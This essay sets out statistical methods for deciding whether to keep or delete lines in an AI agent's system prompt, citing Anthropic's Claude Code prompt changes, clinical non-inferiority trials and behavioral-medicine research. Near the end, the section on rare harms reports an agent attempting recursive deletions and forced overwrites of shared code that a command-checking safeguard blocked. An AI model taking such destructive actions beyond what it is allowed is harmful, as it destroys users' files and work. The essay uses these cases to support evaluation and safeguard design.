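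The same thing happens when an operator tries several wordings and reports the best score. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and keep the best candidate if it beat the current instruction. With 16 test items, reused throughout, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on new ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one experiment that started from a competent instruction, the reported gains with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on new items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

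Accepting only improvements that were significant at the 5% level did not solve the problem. On a question-classification task, two models scored 7.4 and 12.3 points lower under this rule than when any apparent gain was accepted, losing most of the available gain in both cases. Shrinking the estimates removed most of the bias on average but still left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings.

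Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items not used in the selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still large, and the researchers estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred new items.

With enough test questions, the winner's curse can be very small. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for better prompts for 11 models on law and mathematics questions, then scored the 6 or 10 best candidates on more than 1,000 separate questions. Depending on the subject and search method, the highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value that gives all the shortlisted prompts nearly equal weight. They present this gap as evidence of the winner's curse, but much of it may be the best prompt's real advantage over the others. In a further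 check against the winning prompt's own performance on fresh data, its score was off by only 0.22 points on average. Their proposed method, which repeatedly uses half the questions to weight the prompts and the other half to score them, was off by 0.24 points from its own target.

The winner's curse has little effect when an operator chooses among ten prompts tested on a thousand tasks, but an operator choosing among dozens tested on 16 tasks can trust almost none of the apparent gain. Between these extremes, it is safest to set aside a few hundred tasks at the start and use them only to measure the effect of the final change.

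### Tests that accumulate over months

The corrections described so far need all the p-values at once. But a team that maintains a prompt usually tests proposed lines one at a time, and has to decide on each before knowing the later results. Rerunning Benjamini–Hochberg on the growing list could reverse old decisions. Correcting each month's tests separately gives little protection if most months have only one test.

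The default here is to leave a new line out of the prompt, so a false positive adds a useless line. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces these additions and so limits the prompt's growth. The simplest method, alpha-spending, divides the allowed 5% chance of a false positive among all future tests. With one test a week for a year, an equal split would set each test's threshold at about 0.001, and few useful lines would pass.

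Other methods let discoveries pay for further tests. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced two of these, and Robertson and colleagues describe an improved version called LORD++. It sets each threshold from earlier results so that

(sum of all thresholds so far) / (number of discoveries so far) ≤ 0.05

with the number of discoveries counted as 1 if there are none. This is the same estimate of the false share that underlies Benjamini–Hochberg. Before the second discovery, the thresholds can add up to only 0.05. After ten discoveries they can add up to 0.5, so a team that keeps finding useful lines can test the next ones less strictly.

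These methods will probably bring only a modest benefit for most prompts. Robertson and colleagues write that the methods work best with more than 1,000 tests, far more than most teams will run on one prompt. If several proposals can wait until the same week, testing them as a batch gives more power, and some online methods are designed for batches.

The tests in such a series are also rarely independent, because a team tends to reuse the same tasks. LORD++ loses its strict guarantee under arbitrary dependence, although *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to tests that depend positively on others close in time. E-values again allow any form of dependence. One method that uses them is e-LOND, which *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) refines. With e-LOND, a team planning 50 tests could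 require an e-value of 1,000 divided by one more than the number of earlier discoveries, so the first discovery would need 1,000 and the fifth 200. In the earlier bet on an instruction that wins 70% of differing pairs, reaching 1,000 takes about 84 such pairs, compared with 36 to reach 20.

Old discoveries can also stop being true. An instruction that helped in January may do nothing after the provider updates the model in June, yet it would still count as a discovery and loosen the thresholds for new tests. Robertson and colleagues describe a variant that gives recent discoveries more weight than old ones. A team that uses it still has to retest old instructions to learn whether to keep them.

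## How much evidence should be required to keep or remove an instruction

In April 2026 Anthropic removed the limit on answer length mentioned earlier from Claude Code's system prompt, four days after releasing it. The instruction allowed 25 words between the agent's actions and limited "final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." Anthropic had added it because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, and several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. While looking into complaints about quality, Anthropic deleted lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed it.

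Anthropic did not publish the name of that evaluation, the number of outputs, the effects of the other lines or how large a loss it would have accepted. It is also unclear whether 3% means three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. Anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. A drop on two models is harder to dismiss as chance, although both models presumably ran the same tasks.

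It isn't surprising that the first tests found nothing. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, the agent passes about 70% of them, and Anthropic ran each task once with the limit and once without it. The standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so the evaluation would miss a true 3-point drop about 70% of the time.

In July the company went much further and removed over 80% of the same product's prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations." Shihipar, who wrote the announcement, says the old prompt constrained the models too much. Anthropic replaced the ban on comments, for example, with an instruction to write code like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom." The result does not show that four fifths of the prompt was useless, because some of the old text was replaced or moved.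 Advice on reviewing and verifying code went into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them, and advice on using tools went into the tools' own descriptions.

Anthropic again gave no margin, sample size or results for individual lines. "No measurable loss" could mean that the tests ruled out a loss of half a point, or only that a 3-point drop was not statistically significant. Comparing the whole old prompt with the whole new one was the right test for the decision, but the effects of helpful and harmful deletions may have canceled out.

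In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview Willison (2026) published that month, Cat Wu of Anthropic said "We don't have complete confidence" that a change to the prompt improves the product. Wu described a set of external evaluations and a larger internal set, which mainly measure whether the agent completes coding tasks. The team is adding tests for behavior that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue, but these do not yet cover everything. The team still gives older models the full prompt.

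Willison also quotes OpenAI's stronger claim that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI describes the evidence only as a sample of its internal runs with coding agents.

### Why a non-significant result is not enough

Suppose an operator collects 400 outputs with a line and 400 without it, and both versions pass exactly 70% of tasks. The p-value is 1, but the 95% confidence interval for the line's effect runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, and a line that adds 6 points would be one of the most valuable in most prompts.

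In small experiments, almost no instruction shows a significant effect, so a team that deletes every line without one could justify deleting nearly any line by testing it on too few samples.

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because companies often want to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes an example in which the estimated difference between two drugs is zero, but the new drug still fails the test because the confidence interval includes an unacceptable loss of effectiveness.

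### Testing whether a deletion is safe

A non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that the deletion does unacceptable harm, and the data have to reject it. The operator proceeds as follows:

1. Before the test, choose a margin *M*, the largest loss that would be acceptable.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that deleting the line lowers the response by *M* or more.
3. Collect outputs with and without the line, and calculate a confidence interval for the loss.
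4. Delete the line only if the whole interval lies below *M*.

For a pass rate *p*, the number of independent outputs needed with each version follows from the earlier sample-size formula. The margin *M* replaces the effect to detect, and 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is one-sided:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *M*²

To rule out a 2-point loss from 70% at the 5% level with 80% power, the operator needs 6.18 × 0.42 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 outputs per version. The stricter 2.5% level that regulators usually use raises this to about 8,240. Running both versions on the same tasks would roughly halve either number.

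The formula assumes that the line truly does nothing. If deleting it helps or harms slightly, the required number changes a lot:

| True effect of the deletion | Outputs per version to rule out a 2-point loss |
|---|---|
| Raises the pass rate by 1 point | 2,900 |
| None | 6,500 |
| Lowers the pass rate by 1 point | 26,000 |

A deletion can pass this test even if it causes a statistically significant loss. If the estimated loss is 1 point and the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8, the deletion does some harm, but less than the operator agreed to accept. The margin therefore has to be a loss the operator would tolerate in return for a shorter prompt.

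The FDA caps the margin at the old drug's whole effect compared with a placebo, and usually expects a smaller one. In the invented example with the word limit, the deployed prompt passes 69% of tasks and an empty prompt passes 67%. Without a similar cap, the operator could set a margin of 3 points and delete all seven lines, including the useful one about running tests.

Small losses can also add up. If an operator makes five deletions in a row and each passes a test with a 2-point margin, the total loss could be nearly 10 points. To prevent this, the operator can compare each new version with a fixed older version as well as with the current one. Testing the doubtful lines as a group also takes fewer outputs than testing them separately, because one comparison takes about 13,000 outputs in total whether the shorter prompt lacks one line or twenty.

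Careless testing is especially dangerous when the aim is to show that deleting an instruction does no harm. EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false claim of non-inferiority more likely, but not a false claim of superiority. In a prompt experiment, deletions will look harmless if the tasks never trigger the instruction, if the judge cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones, or if nearly every output passes anyway.

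When a trial compares a new drug with an old one, the best check is a third group that takes a placebo, because the trial should be able to show that the old drug works. A prompt experiment can likewise include a third version with a known fault, and Anthropic's prompt with the length limit is a good candidate. If a set of evaluations cannot detect the harm from the length limit, it is too weak to use for approving other changes.

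### Evidence for no effect

A Bayes factor for no effect is the probability of the data if the line does nothing, divided by their probability if it does something. "Something" needs a definition. Suppose that the effects of active lines follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation *t*, and that the experiment gives an estimate *d* with standard error *s*. The Bayes factor is then

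√(1 + *t*²/*s*²) × exp(−*d*²*t*² / (2*s*²(*s*² + *t*²)))

When the estimated effect is exactly zero and its standard error is 1.4 points, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is 1.7 if active lines typically have effects of 2 points, and 7.2 if they typically have effects of 10 points. The same data are therefore weak evidence against a small effect and fairly good evidence against a large one. McMillan's Bayes factors of about 10 and 19 also depend on the alternative hypothesis McMillan chose.

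If typical effects are 2 points, a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of no effect takes about 200,000 outputs, even when the estimate is exactly zero. It also tests for an effect of exactly zero, whereas an operator would gladly delete a line that adds 0.1 points. A Bayes factor is useful for distinguishing evidence of no effect from an inconclusive result, but a non-inferiority test is closer to the operator's question.

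### Two default rules

Most experiments will leave many lines with no clear result, and some teams settle these cases with a default rule. One rule is to delete every line that has not shown a benefit. The argument for it goes like this:

1. Every line has a cost in tokens, in maintenance and in possible conflicts with other lines.
2. A line is worth this cost only if it improves something that the operator values.
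3. If a line improved something, a reasonable experiment would show it.
4. The operator should therefore delete any line that has not shown a benefit.

Researchers who design health programs often also aim to keep only the active components. *Guidance on selecting a translational framework for intervention development* calls such a program efficient. *Preventing Revictimization Through a Web-Based Intervention for Primary Caregivers*, the plan for a trial with families of children in care, specifies in advance that if none of the four components has a significant main effect, the researchers will choose the more cost-effective version of each.

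The third premise is the weak point. If a line truly adds 2 points, an experiment with a standard error of 1.4 points will find a significant effect only about 30% of the time, so the rule would usually delete the line. The experiment may also not have measured the benefit the line was written for. Supporters of the rule can reply that a team can restore a line if problems appear. That works well if the problems are frequent and easy to trace to the missing line, but not if they are rare or irreversible.

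The opposite rule is to keep every line that has not been shown to be idle:

1. People usually add a line for a reason, often because the model did something wrong.
2. If the line still works, deleting it can bring the problem back.
3. The problem usually costs more than the line does.
4. An inconclusive experiment leaves a real chance that the line still works.
5. The operator should therefore keep the line until there is good evidence that it is idle.

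This argument is stronger for old safeguards than for most other lines. Newer models may avoid the mistake without help, so the original reason may no longer apply. The third premise also doesn't account for lines that do harm. The length limit in Claude Code would have passed this rule until someone ran the right evaluation.

The rule also makes instructions hard to delete. If someone has to collect 13,000 outputs to remove one sentence, most people will leave it in, and the prompt will keep growing. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a similar problem in drug approval. A company has to reach a fixed e-value for approval and gives up if it expects further trials to cost more than they would bring in. In simulations of antibiotic development, testing in stages with a subsidy from the regulator raised the benefit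 to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials. A company with a long prompt could likewise give its teams a shared budget for testing deletions.

Neither rule accounts for how serious a mistake is. Both treat keeping a useless 15-word line the same as keeping a useless line that confuses the agent, and losing a benefit of 0.5 points the same as losing one of 5 points.

### A threshold based on costs

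The operator can instead compare a line's expected benefit with its standing cost, meaning what it costs to leave the line in the prompt. If both are in points of pass rate, the threshold follows in four steps:

1. Keeping a line with true effect *θ* and standing cost *c* gains *θ* − *c* compared with deleting it.
2. The operator doesn't know *θ*, so the best choice is to keep the line if the expected value of *θ*, given the data, is greater than *c*.
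3. If the true effects of lines vary around zero, the earlier shrinkage formula gives this expected value as *d* × *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²), where *t* is the standard deviation of the true effects, *d* the estimate and *s* its standard error.
4. The operator should therefore keep the line if *d* is greater than *c* × (*t*² + *s*²)/*t*².

With *t* = 2 and *s* = 1.4, the shrinkage factor is 4/5.96, or 0.67, so an observed effect of +3 points becomes an expected effect of +2.

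To estimate the standing cost, suppose a line has 25 tokens, the agent sends 40 requests per task, and a million input tokens cost $5. The line then costs half a cent per task. If a failed task costs $2 to fix, the line must raise the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points to cover its cost. Discounts for reused text would lower this figure, and time spent maintaining the line would raise it. The measured effect already includes any harm to the agent's performance, so the operator should not count that harm again as a cost.

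If a line must add at least 0.25 points to be worth keeping, the operator should keep any line with an estimated effect above about +0.4. A two-sided test at the 5% level would require +2.7. An estimate of +0.4 has a p-value of almost 0.8, but keeping or deleting a line near that threshold has almost the same expected value, so a wrong choice there does little harm on average. The choice of rule matters more for lines with estimates of around +2. Their expected effect is +1.3 points, and a rule based on significance would delete all of them.

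The next table compares the rules for lines whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each entry is the average gain per line compared with deleting every line, after subtracting the standing cost. The true effects average zero in one column and +1 point in the other.

| Rule | Average effect 0 | Average effect +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Keep only lines with a significant benefit | +0.31 | +0.68 |
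| Keep all lines except those with significant harm | +0.13 | +0.90 |
| Keep lines with an expected benefit above their cost | +0.54 | +1.10 |

Deleting unproven lines is the better default if the average line does nothing, and keeping them is better if the average line helps. The rule based on costs is best in both cases, provided that the operator uses roughly the right average and spread of the lines' effects. The results for all the lines in an experiment help to estimate both. If lines add 1 point on average, the operator should shrink each estimate toward +1 instead of zero, and keep even a line with an estimate of zero.

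More data would improve these decisions only modestly. If the operator knew every effect exactly, the average gain in the first column would rise from 0.54 to 0.68 points. That difference may justify collecting more data for a product with millions of users, but a small team can reasonably act on rough estimates.

The calculation also treats each line separately, so if two lines have the same effect, it can lead to removing both when only one should go. Testing the whole shortened prompt would reveal this error.

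### Component selection in behavioral medicine

Researchers in behavioral medicine have recently moved from significance thresholds to expected values. They use the multiphase optimization strategy, a framework set out by the behavioral scientist Linda Collins, to choose the components of programs that help people quit smoking or take their medicine. They test candidate components in a factorial experiment, choose a combination, and then evaluate it in a separate trial.

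One such experiment resembles a test of a five-line prompt. *Optimization of an Information Leaflet to Influence Medication Beliefs* (Green, Hall and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of five components that might improve a leaflet about hormone therapy for women with breast cancer: diagrams, graphics about benefits, detailed information about side effects, answers to common concerns, and quotes and photographs from patients. The analysis covered 1,603 women, most without breast cancer, who each read one of the 32 possible versions and answered questions about their beliefs.

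The researchers set the threshold at p < 0.1 instead of 0.05 because they judged wrongly including a component to be as bad as wrongly leaving one out. Only the material from patients had a significant main effect. After also considering interactions, they kept four components and left out the detailed information about side effects.

Green, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making in the multiphase optimization strategy*, reanalyzed the same experiment without a threshold. They estimated the expected result of every version on beliefs, knowledge and satisfaction, and combined the three with weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best version had only the patient material and the detailed side effects, which the first analysis had rejected. The four-component leaflet ranked seventh. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first analysis considered only beliefs. But even with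 beliefs as the only outcome, the new method chose three components instead of four.

It is uncertain which version is best. Each version had only about 50 readers, the top two scored 0.668 and 0.654, and the analysis used very weak assumptions about the size of the effects, so it shrank the estimates very little. The top score is probably too high because it is the highest of 32 noisy scores. Green and colleagues do not claim to have proved that one leaflet is better, and they plan to test the chosen one further. They also warn against calling the omitted components "inactive", since versions with and without a component may differ only slightly.

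Simulations provide better evidence for choosing by expected value. Strayhorn, Collins and Vanness (2024), in *A posterior expected value approach to decision-making in the multiphase optimization strategy*, found that it was modestly but consistently more accurate than screening by a threshold. Both were far better than choosing components at random. Guastaferro, Moucheraud and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating implementation science and intervention optimization*, describe expected value as the currently suggested approach and recommend plotting each combination's expected result against the resources it requires. In their invented example, a team chooses a package with 75% uptake over one with 100% because the second takes too much of the doctors' time. An operator could plot pass rate against prompt length in the same way.

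When an instruction improves one outcome and worsens another, someone has to decide how much each outcome matters. CADIO's question-and-answer page *I have read Chapter 7 in Collins (2018)* advises researchers to settle this before making any decisions, including whether harm to one outcome rules a component out. In the invented prompt, the word limit makes answers shorter but lowers the pass rate by 10 points. An operator who writes down beforehand that shorter answers justify losing at most 3 points can't later use them to excuse the 10-point loss.

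### Rare harms

Average performance is a poor measure of instructions that prevent rare but serious failures. Suppose an operator deletes one and sees no failure in *n* independent outputs. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of this result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. If 3,000 outputs contain no failures, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

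A rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because an agent that handles a million tasks a month could destroy 1,000 files at that rate. The 3,000 outputs also provide less evidence than they seem to about the instruction "Ask before deleting a file." If 1% of tasks involve deleting a file, only about 30 of the outputs tested the instruction. Even with no failures in those 30, the failure rate on tasks that involve deleting a file could be almost 10%.

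With 3,000 tasks that all involve deleting files, the same result would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for those tasks, or 0.001% of all tasks. At a million tasks a month, that is at most about 10 destroyed files. This assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and are independent. Repeating 30 tasks 100 times each would provide much weaker evidence.

Anthropic removed most of the Claude Code prompt. Shihipar writes that the company had originally given very strong guidance to avoid worst cases such as deleting files. Evaluations of whether the agent completes coding tasks would hardly show whether such cases became more common after the removal. Anthropic may have checked this separately, but its announcement reports only the coding evaluations.

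Very small tests can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi points out that three runs without a failure do not show that it is gone, and by the formula above they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Records of everyday use were more informative about the safeguard against destructive commands, a small command-checking program that the reruns never triggered. In 74 sessions, it blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to overwrite shared code by force. Some of the blocked commands may have been harmless, but the situation the safeguard was meant for was clearly still arising.

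The cost-based threshold also applies to rare harms if the operator puts a value on them. In the earlier example, per 100 tasks, the line about deleting files prevents 0.7 mishandled deletions and causes about one extra failure among the other tasks. With a standing cost of 0.25 points, the line is worth keeping if a mishandled deletion is at least as bad as about 1.8 failed tasks. Most operators would consider it much worse than that. They should also not shrink the estimated benefit as they would for ordinary lines, because a bell curve of typical effects fits rare disasters badly.

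### Rules for three kinds of instruction

The right standard of evidence depends on what the instruction is for:

| Kind of instruction | Example | What to test | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Keep answers under 100 words" | Its effect on average results, including side effects | When its expected benefit is below its standing cost |
| Rarely triggered | "Ask before deleting a file" | The failure rate with and without it, on tasks that trigger it | When the rate without it is acceptably low on those tasks |
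| Mandatory | A disclosure that the law requires | Whether the model complies, and at what cost | When the requirement ends |

For ordinary instructions, the operator can estimate all the effects in one experiment, shrink the estimates, and select the instructions that fall below the threshold. Before deleting them, the operator should compare the deployed prompt with the shortened one on new tasks, using a single non-inferiority margin for the whole group. Correcting for multiple tests matters less because the decision to delete depends on this one comparison.

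If an instruction is rarely triggered, an inconclusive result is a reason to keep it. The operator should decide beforehand what failure rate would be acceptable, then write enough tasks that trigger the instruction to test for that rate. For example, no failures in 300 independent tasks rules out a rate above 1%. If nobody can say what would trigger the instruction, the operator can look for cases in past incidents and usage records. If there are none, the operator can reasonably treat the instruction like any other.

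Mandatory instructions stay in the prompt regardless of their average effect, so the useful experiments compare different wordings. Where a program can enforce the requirement, it usually should. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study, an older model overestimated time in two of three runs both with and without a written rule about time estimates. An automatic check caught a forbidden punctuation mark in a draft, and the agent then removed it. These samples are very small, but a program that blocks an action does not depend on the model following an instruction.

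### Retesting on each new model

An estimate of an instruction's effect applies to the model it was measured on. Anthropic uses different prompts for different models, which suggests that older models can still benefit from instructions that newer ones no longer need. The company now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the Claude Code prompt, and will also give changes that might make the agent less capable a longer trial period and a gradual release.

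Results from the old model are still a useful starting point. Take the line with an observed effect of +3 and an expected effect of +2, and suppose effects typically change by 1.5 points from one model to the next. If a new experiment of the same size on the new model gives an estimate of zero, the two results together give an expected effect of about +0.7. That is still above the 0.25 points needed to justify keeping a line, so the operator should keep it for now.

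Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and when to test it again. This would also help with the many lines whose purpose nobody remembers. On a new model, the operator should test the deployed prompt, a shortened version, and each rarely triggered instruction on its own set of tasks. Lines that an earlier test rejected may be worth retesting, since a new model can have new faults.

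*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that providers sometimes update models without giving them a new version number, so the operator may not know that the model has changed. Running a small, fixed set of tasks every week with the same prompt can reveal a large change. The set should include some tasks that test rarely triggered instructions, because an update could weaken a safeguard without affecting the average score.
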